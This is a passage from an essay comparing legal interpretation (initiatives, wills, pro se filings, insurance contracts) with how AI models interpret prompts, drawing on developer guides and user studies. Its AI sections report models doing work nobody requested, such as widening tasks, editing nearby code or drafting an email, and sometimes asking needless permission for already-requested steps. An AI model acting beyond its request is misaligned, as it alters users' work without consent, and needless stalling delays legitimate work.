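The California Supreme Court's *People v. Weidert* (1985) shows how far this presumption can go. A doctor accused David Weidert, then seventeen, of burgling his office. Soon after turning eighteen, Weidert killed the former lookout, who could have testified about the burglary. Under a 1978 initiative, killing a witness to prevent testimony "in any criminal proceeding" carried the death penalty or life without parole. But because of Weidert's age at the time of the burglary, the burglary case would probably have gone to juvenile court, and under another California statute a juvenile case is not a criminal proceeding.

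The court presumes that lawmakers know existing statutes and how judges have interpreted them, and it extended this presumption to voters. It reasoned that voters were "deemed aware" of the juvenile-court statute but had approved a measure that didn't mention juvenile cases. It also deemed them aware of six other Penal Code sections with broader wording than the measure's, such as one on bribing "any witness". Weidert therefore faced 25 years to life for murder, unless prosecutors could prove that he had expected a criminal trial. Justice Lucas, dissenting on this point, thought the people behind the initiative had probably never considered such a result. He cited a "widely held belief" that juvenile delinquency hearings are really criminal proceedings.

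The majority also relied on lenity and a defendant's right to fair warning, since the phrase "criminal proceeding" doesn't bring a juvenile hearing to mind. This argument doesn't depend on what voters knew. Like Barrett's defence of the ordinary reader, it concerns the people a law binds. It may well justify the outcome, but it can't support the presumption in disputes where nobody faces punishment.

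*Interpretation of Initiatives by Reference to Similar Statutes* (Sutro, 1994) presents evidence that the presumption is false. California's 1990 ballot pamphlet ran to 222 pages, and an average voter would have needed about ten hours to read it, even skipping the text of the measures. Twenty days before the 1992 election, only 39% of voters had heard of the best known of three major measures on taxes and spending. Sutro wants courts to consult only what the state officially sends to voters, mainly the pamphlet. Courts would then use only material that voters had received, though one analysis Sutro cites concluded that most voters don't read it.

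Jane Schacter, who later worked with Nourse on the Senate interviews, carried out a wider study in *The pursuit of 'popular intent'* (1995). It examined 53 decisions on initiative statutes, covering ten years of rulings by the highest courts in the places that allow initiatives. In the vast majority, the judges said they were looking for what the voters intended, and they looked for it in the wording, related statutes, earlier opinions, canons and sometimes the ballot pamphlet. Only one opinion mentioned news coverage or advertising, which research suggests voters consult most. Schacter concludes that a single popular intent is largely an illusion, and that courts should openly adopt rules designed for the weaknesses of the initiative process rather than start studying television advertisements.

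Courts that presume voters know the law sometimes depart from the literal text. In 1982 Californians approved a definition of insanity that required a defendant to be incapable of understanding the act "and" of distinguishing right from wrong. The state's supreme court decided that the voters had meant to restore an English test from 1843, under which either incapacity was enough, and so read "and" as "or". The court may have corrected a real drafting error. But its explanation depends on millions of voters having had a view about that test, which Schacter considers "strikingly implausible".

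In *Interpretation on the Borderline* (1997), Frickey would keep the canons but justify them differently. Initiatives go through no committee and are probably more ambiguous than ordinary statutes, so Frickey wants courts to be cautious about letting them displace existing law. Courts would read an initiative narrowly where it conflicts with older law, work hard to avoid constitutional problems, and give rules such as lenity extra force. This approach doesn't require voters to have heard of a canon, but it does mean that a court may give a majority less change than it voted for.

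Gilbert (2013), in *Interpreting Initiatives*, objects to Frickey's approach for that reason and proposes looking for the median voter's preference. Suppose three people prefer tax rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and each likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite. In two-way votes, 10% beats either alternative by two to one. More generally, when people with preferences of this kind vote on a single issue, the middle voter's choice beats any other option in a two-way vote. Gilbert would have a court list the plausible readings of an ambiguous initiative and choose the one the median voter would have liked best, even if that voter opposed the measure. The court would give no special weight to the drafters' preference, although they know the text best. Opinion polls might be useful evidence.

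Gilbert looks to what voters would have wanted, which is more realistic than presuming they knew the case law. The median Californian in 1978 would probably have wanted the initiative to protect witnesses in juvenile cases too, which would leave fair warning as the main reason to rule for Weidert. But voters may have no preference about a technical ambiguity. The single-issue condition is also hard to meet for a measure as long as California's 1990 "Big Green" environmental initiative, which had 13,665 words.

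### Homemade wills

A woman wrote her will without legal help and left "all moneys of which I die possessed" to her nephews and nieces. The dispute over the will, *Perrin v Morgan*, reached Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, in 1943. She had £689 in the bank and £32,783 in investments, according to the House of Lords' report of the case. Since 1725, English judges had taken "money" in a will to mean cash. On that reading, the nephews and nieces would have received the bank balance and little else, and the investments would have passed as if she had made no will.

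The Lords held that "money" included the investments. Lord Simon said, "It is time the popular meaning prevailed over the legal" (quoted in *Legal Phraseology*, Otago Daily Times, 1943). The Australian law firm Chamberlains attributes the decision mainly to the will being homemade, since lay people commonly use "money" for everything they own.

In California, the effect of technical words in a will depends partly on whether the writer knew their technical sense. Under section 21122 of the California Probate Code, such words carry their technical sense unless the context shows otherwise, or unless the writer drew up the will alone and "was unacquainted with the technical sense". In *Wells Fargo Bank v. Huse* (1976), the court explained that when someone skilled in law uses a technical term in a document, it is a sign that they meant its legal definition. For example, lawyers use "personal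 property" to mean everything except land and buildings, including shares and bank accounts, while a layperson writing their own will may mean the furniture. The California Supreme Court considered a dispute over this phrase in 1957.

A will is meant to carry out its writer's wishes, so there is less reason to hold the writer to other people's vocabulary. *Interpreting a Testator's Intent from the Language of Her Will* opens with the remark that the so-called plain meaning of a will is other people's meaning, not the writer's. The writer also cannot learn from a misreading, because no one interprets the will until the writer has died. And some people have no time to consult a lawyer. Horton (2020), *Do-It-Yourself Wills*, includes sixteen wills that San Franciscans signed within a week of dying, and nine of them were self-made.

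Courts still need words to interpret. The law firm Hammerle Finley describes a Texas case in which a man's siblings argued that "Family" in his handwritten will included them as well as his son. The trial court ruled for the son. On appeal, the judges said they had to consider what the words meant, not what the man had intended to write. Horton describes another case, in which Lafayette Jenkins downloaded a will form from the California bar's website. Apparently confused by the instructions, he named himself as the only beneficiary, so even a court that read the will generously could not learn from it who should inherit.

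### Complaints filed without a lawyer

American courts are also lenient towards people who sue without a lawyer (pro se litigants). The leading case is *Haines v. Kerner* (1972). Officials put Francis Haines, an Illinois prisoner, in solitary confinement for hitting another inmate with a shovel. He complained that sleeping on the cell floor had aggravated a foot injury and that the prison had punished him without a fair process. The lower courts dismissed his case, but the U.S. Supreme Court revived it, saying that it held pro se complaints "to less stringent standards than formal pleadings drafted by lawyers".

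The Court applied the rule again in *Erickson v. Pardus* (2007). Colorado prison officials had stopped William Erickson's treatment for hepatitis C after blaming him for a missing syringe. He wrote that this was endangering his life, but the lower courts found his claims of harm too vague. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. Two weeks earlier, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, the Court had made it harder for complaints in general to survive dismissal, so the allowance for unrepresented people mattered more.

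Leniency carries fairly little risk at this stage, because a generous reading of a complaint only gives the plaintiff a chance to produce evidence and doesn't decide who wins. If the judge has misunderstood the claim, both sides have months to correct the mistake. Courts are also more lenient about wording than about procedure. In *McNeil v. United States* (1993), a prisoner had sued the government before filing the required claim with the responsible agency. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal, noting that it had never excused unrepresented people from the ordinary procedural rules.

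A generous reading can even hurt the writer. In *Castro v. United States* (2003), a prisoner filed what he called a motion for a new trial. The judge treated it as a broader kind of challenge to the conviction, perhaps to give it the best chance. But the law severely restricts a second challenge of that kind, and when the prisoner later tried to bring one, the lower courts held that the relabeled motion had counted as his first. The Supreme Court ruled that a judge may relabel a motion this way only after telling the litigant, explaining the consequences, and letting them withdraw or change it.

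### Standard forms and contracts between firms

An insurer knows how people in its trade read the policies it writes, and the customer usually doesn't. *Read But Not Understood?*, a study of homeowners' insurance, notes that most consumers accept standard contracts without trying to read them, and that even diligent readers struggle to understand what they imply. Courts respond by interpreting an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it, a rule called *contra proferentem* ("against the one who puts it forward").

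In *Gaunt v. John Hancock* (1947), a man had applied for life insurance, paid the first premium and taken the medical examination, but died before head office approved the application. Under the form, cover would run from the date of the examination if the company approved the application before the applicant's death. Judge Learned Hand accepted that an underwriter might see that this left the man uninsured until approval. But the insurer had to pay, because it had written the form for "persons utterly unacquainted with the niceties of life insurance", who would expect their premium to buy immediate cover.

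Some courts go further and protect a customer's reasonable expectations even where the wording is clear. In *C & J Fertilizer v. Allied Mutual* (1975), a burglary policy covered only break-ins that left visible marks on the outside of the building. Thieves had taken chemicals from an Iowa fertiliser plant, leaving tyre tracks outside and a damaged door inside, but no marks on the building's exterior. The Iowa Supreme Court ruled for the plant because it thought a customer would expect a policy to exclude thefts by employees, but not a real burglary by someone skilled enough to leave the outer door intact. This rule protects customers who never read their policy's definitions, but it makes it harder for insurers to limit what a policy covers.

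*Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (2003), by Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, argues for the opposite treatment when both parties are firms. It proposes that courts interpret these contracts mainly from the text, unless the parties have asked them to consider more evidence. A firm that makes many contracts can tolerate occasional misreadings, because some will go against it and others in its favour. It may prefer that risk to the cost of a trial about what the negotiators said. A textual rule also makes it harder for a firm to invent a private meaning after a deal has gone badly.

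Schwartz and Scott's argument relies on the parties drafting repeatedly as well as having expertise. Someone who writes only one will can't offset a bad reading with later good ones. Schwartz and Scott therefore limit their theory to firms, which they define to include companies with at least five employees. But a five-person company may have no lawyer and may sign insurance forms it doesn't understand. The Iowa court thought C & J Fertilizer needed protection even though it was a company.

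### Why voters get different treatment

Courts could treat voters like the woman who left "all moneys", since neither knew the technical meaning of the words. However, a judge can find out how one woman spoke and what she owned, but can't do the same for millions of people casting secret ballots. An initiative also binds strangers, including people who voted against it, and they need to know what it requires, whereas hardly anyone arranges their affairs around the exact wording of a living person's will.

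These are good reasons to keep initiatives close to their text and to existing law. But they concern readers and evidence, so courts could give them openly without claiming that voters knew earlier decisions. Drafters, who often work for well-financed groups, are more likely to know those decisions. Gilbert mentions a proposal to interpret initiatives against their drafters, much as courts interpret insurance policies against insurers. This would give drafters more reason to write clearly, but if they failed, the voters who wanted the law would lose too.

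Correcting a misreading is also slow. In California, a change to an initiative statute generally takes effect only if voters approve it. In *Weidert*, the court noted that two bills to add juvenile cases had passed the state senate and then died in committee. Voters made the change through another initiative in 1990, five years after the decision.

### What leniency costs

When courts give up firm rules, results may become harder to predict and disputes more tempting. Horton (2015), in *Wills Law on the Ground*, describes this as the main objection to the flexible standards that reformers introduced into American wills law from 1990, and notes that neither side had much hard evidence. Horton's later study of 1,133 wills in two California counties provides some evidence. Someone filed a formal objection in about 15% of estates with self-made wills, compared with about 8% of those with lawyers'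 wills. After allowing for other factors, such as whether the will treated similar relatives unequally, Horton found that handwritten wills in Alameda County had about five times the odds of a dispute. In San Francisco, the clear increase was for homemade wills with witnesses, which had about three times the odds. None of the thirteen software-made wills in Alameda led to a dispute, but that is too few to prove much.

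These figures show that self-made wills are riskier, but not that lenient reading is the cause. Both groups of wills came before the same courts under the same law, and an objection could be about a forged signature rather than the meaning of a word. Stricter courts didn't prevent long disputes. Horton mentions a Philadelphia man's homemade will that judges were still interpreting in 1890, 68 years after it first came to court.

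The English case *Vucicevic v Aleksic* (2017) shows how much work it can take to interpret a homemade will. A Montenegrin-born man had left property to the Serbian Orthodox Church in a handwritten will. HSF Kramer's *High court rules homemade unclear will is valid and creates trust* (2017) reports that the court concluded he wanted the church to hold it for people in need in Kosovo, especially children. Hodge Jones & Allen, another law firm, calls the case unusually complex and notes that it involved eight defendants and a forensic expert who examined a crossed-out passage, with judgment coming nearly three years after the man's death. A stricter court might have finished sooner, but it could have given the church an outright gift that he never meant to make.

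Any special rule for lay writers also invites arguments about who counts as one. California's rule on technical words covers only a person who drew up the will "solely". Tom Von Gogh, a man in Horton's study who had limited use of his hands, dictated his will to a friend. If it had contained a technical term, a relative could have argued that he hadn't drawn it up alone. People who fill in a form from a website are just as hard to classify, because a lawyer probably chose most of the words. For complaints, a federal appeals court held in *Tracy v. Freshwater* (2010) that lawyers who represent themselves ordinarily get no allowance, and that experienced litigants may get less than beginners. These distinctions fit the allowance more closely to what the writer knows, but they also give the parties more to dispute.

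Leniency may also weaken the incentive to draft well. This worry is most convincing for writers who will write again and can afford advice, and much less so for someone writing a will in hospital, who probably doesn't know how courts read wills and so can't be responding to their leniency. Strictness towards repeat writers doesn't guarantee clear drafting either. Michelle Boardman, in *Contra Proferentem* (2006), argues that insurers often keep ambiguous clauses that courts have interpreted against them, because they now know what those clauses mean and can set their prices accordingly. But a customer who reads the same clause still can't tell what it covers.

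## What interpretive habits do AI models have, and how often do they change?

Someone who writes instructions for an AI model can't assume that the next model will interpret them as the last one did, whereas insurers can expect courts to keep reading an old clause the same way. Much of what outsiders know about models' interpretive habits comes from prompting guides, which developers publish for the businesses and programmers who build on their models. (A prompt is the text a person gives a model to act on.) A typical guide explains how a new model differs from earlier ones and suggests wording for it. Anthropic's general guide covers sixteen Claude models and points to nine further guides for particular ones.

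In the guides, companies describe their own products. They do admit faults, such as models that stop before the work is done, and customers would soon notice if a model described as literal wasn't. But they mostly write that a model "might" or "tends to" do something, and rarely give a figure for how often, comparable to Mendelson's count of the times the Supreme Court declined to apply a canon. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* also says that language models are "inherently nondeterministic", so the same prompt can produce different results on different tries.

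### What a model does with a gap

Four habits matter most to a writer: how broadly the model applies an instruction, whether it treats a question as a request to act, whether it adds things nobody asked for, and whether it asks or guesses when something is unclear.

Suppose someone editing a report asks Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's models, to put the dates in the first section in bold, and the other sections contain dates too. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, the model "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another", so the later dates would probably stay as they are. Anthropic advises stating the scope, for example by adding "Apply this formatting to every section, not just the first one." The habit resembles *expressio unius*, and a writer who knows about it can displace it just as easily.

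A programmer who asks "can you suggest some changes" may get only suggestions. A model can also make the opposite mistake and start rewriting a login page when the programmer has only remarked that it seems slow. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers operators a passage telling Claude that when a user is describing a problem, asking a question or thinking out loud, it should report its findings and not apply a fix until the user asks for one. Anthropic recommends setting such limits because Fable 5 occasionally does things nobody requested, such as drafting an email.

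Models also differ in how much they add to a task. When asked to fix one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and build in flexibility that the programmer didn't want. Opus 4.8 is less inclined to do this, since it "does not infer requests you didn't make". Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the next Opus model can add steps or use its own judgement about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* mentions that the model might also fix nearby code, while *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has advice for customers whose coding agent "reports nearby problems without fixing them". A programmer who had learned to write "leave everything else alone" might now need to ask the model to fix nearby problems too.

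When an instruction is unclear, a model can ask or guess. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for the user to confirm it. If someone asks it to tidy up a customer list, it might propose merging the duplicates and then stop. A user at their desk can answer right away, but someone who left the model working overnight would come back to a question. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them.

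Some models ask unnecessary questions. Fable 5.1 sometimes asks "Shall I apply this?" about a step the original request already covered. Anthropic supplies a passage that discourages such questions, but warns that it can also make the model less likely to ask when a request is ambiguous.

A model may also do a bit of both. In a sample run that OpenAI published for GPT-4.1, the system prompt told the model to keep working until it had solved the problem, and the user's whole bug report was "Bug: Typerror...". The model answered that the report was too vague to start debugging right away, then began looking through the project's files for clues.

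### Nineteen months of guides

In April 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more literal than its predecessors, which had inferred people's intentions more freely. In its guide to the Claude 4 models, also from 2025, Anthropic told customers who liked the "above and beyond" behaviour of earlier models that they might now have to ask for it. A year after GPT-4.1, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 and said that the model "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models had read them loosely or skipped parts. The table lists these descriptions alongside later ones.

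| Date | Model | Habit the developer describes | What a writer may need to do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Follows the words more closely than earlier GPT models | State the desired behaviour in one firm sentence | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Claude 4 | Follows instructions more precisely and may leave out extras | Ask for the extras | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Takes literally what earlier models read loosely | Revise old prompts | Anthropic |
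| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another | State the scope | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Needs only brief instructions; older detailed ones can make its work worse | Shorten or delete old instructions | Anthropic |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | May widen the task | Say where the task ends | Anthropic |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | May fix nearby code, or ask permission for work already requested | List what to leave alone, and what needs no approval | Anthropic |
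| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | May wait for confirmation when intent is unclear | Say which decisions it can make itself | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | May report nearby problems without fixing them | Say who is responsible for the code | Anthropic |

Each guide compares a model with the same developer's earlier models, so the table can't show whether Opus 4.7 is more literal than GPT-4.1. It does suggest that models became more literal until the spring of 2026, and that the pattern was less clear after that.

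In July 2026, Anthropic described a move from giving Claude Code rules to letting it use judgement. The old system prompt told the model not to write comments, which are notes in the code for human readers, by default. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code, including how heavily it is commented. To follow the new instruction, the model has to look at the existing code, which the old rule didn't require. Anthropic cut most of the old prompt "with no measurable loss" on its coding tests, which suggests that the newer models didn't need those rules to write working code. The tests might not measure whether users got the comments they wanted.

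Anthropic now trusts Opus 5, among other models, with more judgement, but Opus 5 can still take a limit on what to report very literally. The same model may add work nobody requested and also obey a restriction more strictly than the writer expected, so writers can't rely on a general description such as "literal" or "good at inferring intent".

### "Only report high-severity issues"

Many software teams use a model to check new code for bugs. Suppose a team's standing prompt includes "only report high-severity issues", and the team tests each new model on a program with 20 known bugs, 5 of them severe. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic describes the effect in its guide to Opus 4.8.

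The old model finds 12 of the 20 bugs, 4 severe and 8 minor. It follows the instruction loosely and reports 10 of them, including 6 minor ones. The new model finds 16, including all 5 severe ones, and follows the instruction by reporting only those 5. The team measures recall, the share of known bugs that appear in the report, and sees it fall from 50% to 25%. The team could easily conclude that the new model is worse at finding bugs, although it found more of them, including a severe one that the old model missed.

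Anthropic warns that a team with a prompt like this may see lower recall after switching to Opus 4.8. The model may examine the code just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it considers below the stated threshold. Precision, the share of reported problems that are real, typically rises. Anthropic attributes the lower recall to the team's instructions rather than the model's ability. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer that explanation, but a team can check it by removing the threshold and counting the reported bugs again.

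The new model arguably read the instruction correctly. If the team wanted to hear only about severe bugs, it now has a better report. But the team may have written the line to stop an older model from reporting trivial issues, expecting that it would still report moderately serious bugs. In that case, the team is like the parents who say "6:15" to get their child to dinner at 6:30, and its wording stops working once a model follows it exactly.

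The team noticed the change only because it already knew about the 20 bugs. In everyday use nobody has such a list, and a short report might mean the code is good.

Anthropic suggests asking the model to report every bug it finds, with its confidence and an estimate of severity for each, and filtering the results in a separate step. For teams that want a single step, it suggests replacing words like "important" with a concrete test, such as reporting any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and omitting only matters of style and naming. Literal reading doesn't remove the need for such a test, because a model that faithfully obeys "only report high-severity issues" still has to decide what counts as high severity if the team hasn't told it.

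### The same model at a different setting

A model's habits can also depend on its effort setting, which controls how much thinking and other work it does before answering. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as literal "particularly at lower effort levels". At the two lowest of its five levels, the model limits its work to what the user asked for. At higher effort, Fable 5 can do tidying that nobody requested. A programmer who wants one bug fixed and nothing else touched may therefore need to state that limit at high effort but not at low effort.

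It can be hard to tell whether a model has read a request narrowly or done less work. If Opus 4.8 puts only the first section's dates in bold, it may have taken the request to cover only that section, or it may not have thought about the others. More precise wording helps if it read the request narrowly, but raising the effort level may work better if it didn't think about the other sections. Anthropic recommends raising effort when a model's reasoning on a hard problem seems shallow. Low effort also affects behavior other than scope. At low effort, Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to answer from memory instead of searching, and Fable 5.2 is more likely to stop early than it is at higher settings.

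What someone learns about a setting on one model may not apply to another. Anthropic warns that the names of the levels "don't correspond to the same amount of thinking across models", and advises customers to repeat their tests even if they tested the previous version. Defaults also differ between products. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code to "xhigh", the second-highest level, while requests that businesses send directly to Fable 5.2 default to "high".

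Ordinary users can change the effort setting in Claude's own chat app. An Anthropic help page says that lower effort means briefer thinking and fewer checks. A user might reasonably take this to be about speed and quality, and might not realize that lower effort could also change how broadly Claude applies an instruction. In an operator's product, the operator's software can set the effort level, and on some platforms it can change it partway through a conversation.

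### Habits that resist instructions

A known habit is a smaller problem if a few words can correct it. OpenAI claims that a single firm sentence is "almost always sufficient" to correct GPT-4.1, and offers some evidence that short instructions have large effects. It added three reminders to the system prompt, telling the model to keep going until the problem is solved, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each step. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rose by close to 20%. In OpenAI's experiments, explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, so most of the gain probably came from the other two reminders. Without them, the model was apparently stopping too early or guessing at things it could have looked up.

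Other habits are harder to change. When Opus 4.8 designs a web page, it tends to choose a cream background, traditional serif lettering and touches of terracotta. Anthropic reports that an instruction such as "don't use cream" usually makes the model switch to another fixed set of colours. Ruling out the default doesn't tell the model what to use instead, so a customer who wants control has to name the colours, or ask the model to propose several designs and then pick one.

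In Anthropic's tests, telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking first at medium effort or above. Only a lower effort setting helps. Blackstone's drafters could bind the king by naming him, but a user who can't change the setting has no wording that will stop the model from thinking first.

### How long a habit lasts

When operators switch to a new model, some of their old prompts correct habits that the new model doesn't have. Operators used to write "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because earlier Claude models used their tools too little. The same instruction may make Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use tools too much, and Anthropic recommends calmer wording. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told, so an old reminder to double-check makes it check too often. OpenAI advises customers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions like "be concise",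 because the model is already more concise than earlier ones. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's advice to treat the earlier GPT-5.5 as "a new model family to tune for" and to begin with the smallest prompt that does the job.

Habits can also return after they seem to have gone. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the instructions Anthropic gives its models and called the models' quirks "moving targets". The Fable 5 prompt discouraged bullet points in most writing, while the Fable 5.1 prompt allows them wherever they help, except in friendly or emotional conversations and when the model declines a request. Breunig also followed several instructions through four versions of Opus and concluded that training removes some habits for good, while others, such as overusing the word "honestly", come back. This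 evidence comes from outside Anthropic, but it is indirect. The company may have dropped an instruction because the model no longer needed it, or because the company wanted something different.

Legal conventions change much more slowly than AI models' habits. The English rule on "money" in wills lasted from 1725 until 1943, and congressional drafters had forty years to get used to *Chevron*. Even the changes Mendelson tracked happened over ten years. The table above, by contrast, covers nineteen months. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which prompted opposite advice about nearby code, came out within a few months of each other.

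Operators, however, have more control than legislatures over when their interpreter changes. When a court adopts a new canon, it often applies it to old statutes, and Congress can't ask to keep the previous reading. A business that builds on Claude names the model it wants in each request, so it can stay with one it has tested for as long as Anthropic offers it. A user of the finished product has no such control and may not hear that the operator has switched models, whereas Supreme Court decisions are public and lawyers follow them closely.

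Writers can also learn a model's habits faster than a court's. A programmer can compare how two models respond to the same prompt in minutes, whereas a drafter may wait years for a court to interpret a clause. Whether a habit is stable enough to draft against therefore depends on how quickly the writer can learn it. An operator with a good set of tests could adjust to a new model within days and use what it learned for the next few months. Someone who asks a chatbot for help every few weeks might have only a handful of conversations with a model before the operator replaces it.

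## Do ordinary users know how a model will read them, and do they learn?

Someone who opens a chatbot every few weeks has little chance to study it, but may still be able to work with its habits without being able to describe them, like the congressional drafters who know no Latin. For example, a user may type "fix this" instead of "could you take a look at this?" because the blunter version gets results.

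Conversely, someone may say confidently that AI models take everything literally and still write instructions that go wrong, because that description is out of date or too general to help. That person can describe a supposed habit of the models but doesn't meet the knowledge condition.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even an engineer who knew everything about a model's design and training data might not be able to predict how it would respond in different situations. Engineers and ordinary users both have to learn how a model behaves by observing it, although engineers can run far more tests.

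### Leaving out the verb

What users leave unsaid in their prompts can show what they expect of a model. For *How to Do Things with Prompts* (2026), Šekrst and Karlić collected 2,000 English prompts from ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, half from 2023 and half from 2025. When a prompt asked for a task rather than a fact, they recorded whether it named the action. "Translate the text below" names the action, while "Here is the song" and a block of code pasted in without comment do not. The share of these prompts that named the action fell from 62.9% in 2023 to 48.0% in 2025. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was the largest change they found.

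Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have come to treat ChatGPT as good at working out what they mean. This is plausible as an account of how much users now rely on the model, but the researchers classified the prompts and did not check whether the answers were what people wanted. A person who pastes in code without comment may hope for an explanation and get a repaired version. Users might leave out the verb because they know from experience how ChatGPT will interpret the prompt, because they overestimate it, or just because typing less is easier and they can correct a wrong guess with one more message.

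The changes in how users phrased requests don't suggest that they were learning to avoid misreadings. Requests like "Can you translate this song?" fell from about 25% to 12% of indirect requests. Users who had learned that a model may treat a polite question as only a question would also drop this form, but they would presumably switch to plain commands, and commands fell too, from 34% to 28% of all requests. The share of fragments, such as "to English", and of material without any instruction grew, and both leave more for the model to infer.

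Šekrst and Karlić acknowledge that their sample has limits. People may prefer to share conversations that went well, which would make relying on inference look safer than it is. ChatGPT also gained many users between 2023 and 2025, so the later prompts may come from a different sort of person, and the figures can't be used to establish that any individual changed how they write.

More than half of the prompts (53.8% in 2023 and 58.3% in 2025) continued an earlier conversation. "Do the same for the rest" doesn't name an action, but almost any reader could work it out from the earlier messages, so a user who types it isn't relying on a special habit of the model. Among opening prompts, the share that named the action fell 12.2 points, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Most of the shift therefore remains when follow-ups are excluded, though a majority of opening prompts still named the action.

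### A colleague and a "literal executor"

People who use AI heavily at work can have almost the opposite picture of it. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 software engineers, researchers and designers at a large technology company to think of a project that would take a few months. Each then spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI system that used the best models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The order of the two briefs varied between participants.

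The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, about twice the 175-word average for colleagues. Participants told the AI what format to use, which sources to consult and when to stop and report. One of them, planning a home renovation, listed San Francisco's building and planning departments for the AI but would have left them out for a human expert, who should already know where to go. Another worried that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. Petridis and colleagues describe this as a belief that AI is a "literal executor", which follows the wording of an instruction but misses its intent.

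These participants were drafting against a convention, or at least against one they believed existed. One gave the AI permission to explore as widely as it saw fit, which serves the same purpose as "and other animals" in the market ban. No brief for a colleague included such a permission, because participants took a colleague's freedom for granted.

The difference in length somewhat exaggerates how literal participants thought the AI was. They also wrote more for the AI because they assumed it could absorb any amount of material, and they cut the colleague's brief to save the colleague's time. Besides expecting the AI to be literal, they feared it would "steamroll" ahead, choosing one direction when the brief was unclear and putting all its effort into that. Someone with both beliefs expects the AI to follow explicit instructions literally and guess boldly when it has none. This is fairly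 close to Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 5, which can widen a task but also apply a restriction very strictly.

But Petridis and colleagues never ran the briefs through a model, because they wanted to isolate what people believed. So we can't tell from their results whether the long briefs would have worked better than the short ones. Detailed instructions written for older models can make Claude Fable 5's work worse, so an experienced user who learned on the models of 2025 could even get a poorer result than a newcomer who types two sentences.

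### How the two pictures compare

The people who shared their ChatGPT conversations increasingly left the model to work out what they meant, while the professionals spelled it out. The difference must be partly due to the task. A bad translation takes seconds to spot and replace, but a misunderstanding in a project of several months wastes far more time. The same engineer might write a page of instructions for a research project and, later that day, paste in an error message without comment.

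Expertise probably matters too. Šekrst and Karlić took a preliminary look at prompts from online communities that discuss prompting techniques and found that they were becoming more explicit, the opposite of the trend among ordinary users. They have not yet fully compared the two groups.

Some users expect a model to infer what they mean, and others expect it to read them literally. Either view could be right for the tasks they have in mind, but both are too general to guide drafting. A user who relies on inference won't think to tell Claude Opus 4.8 that a formatting instruction applies to every section. One who expects a literal reading may specify this, but also give the model many instructions it didn't need.

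Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers noticed people bringing the wrong expectations to models. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) gave people without AI expertise a prototype tool for designing a chatbot by writing prompts. Participants tried ideas as they occurred to them rather than testing systematically. According to the paper, they also struggled because they expected the model to respond to instructions as a person would and generalised too much from what they saw. Models have since become far better at following instructions, so the particular failures of 2023 may be a poor guide to current products.

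*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) found that many participants were still unsure how much detail to give an AI agent. The study watched 31 people use two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Some thought they should take the agent through the job one step at a time, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote a very detailed first prompt to stop the agent from going astray. One said "you've got to sit there and make sure that your initial prompt is perfect."

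The people who typed only the first step had a sensible plan, which would have worked with a human assistant who knew more was coming. Their experience with chatbots may have encouraged it, since a chatbot answers each message and waits for the next. They were fluent and knew what they wanted, but they misjudged how the model would read them. Most participants finished their tasks reasonably well, although Shome and colleagues had deliberately chosen easy ones.

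### Can people predict what a model will do?

Researchers could test this directly by showing people an instruction, asking what a model will do with it, and comparing their predictions with what the model does. For instance, they could ask whether "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" will lead Claude to edit the code. Tobia, Slocum and Nourse did something similar for the canons when they asked Americans whether a rule about dogs and cats covers a rabbit. Studies that do this for AI models are hard to find. The nearest ones test whether people can predict a model's answers, which is a different skill.

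In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants first estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, on questions from 79 kinds of task, and trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. They used its predictions to check how well people's expectations would match the actual performance of eight AI models.

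When overestimating and underestimating a model counted as equally bad, people's expectations matched GPT-4 best of the eight models. But when mistakes were so serious that someone would use a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would be right, GPT-4 had the worst match, though only by a small margin. People who saw an impressive answer became too confident about other questions. In one example, Meta's Llama 2 model correctly tracked which football player was in which position after a series of swaps. People then expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, and it failed.

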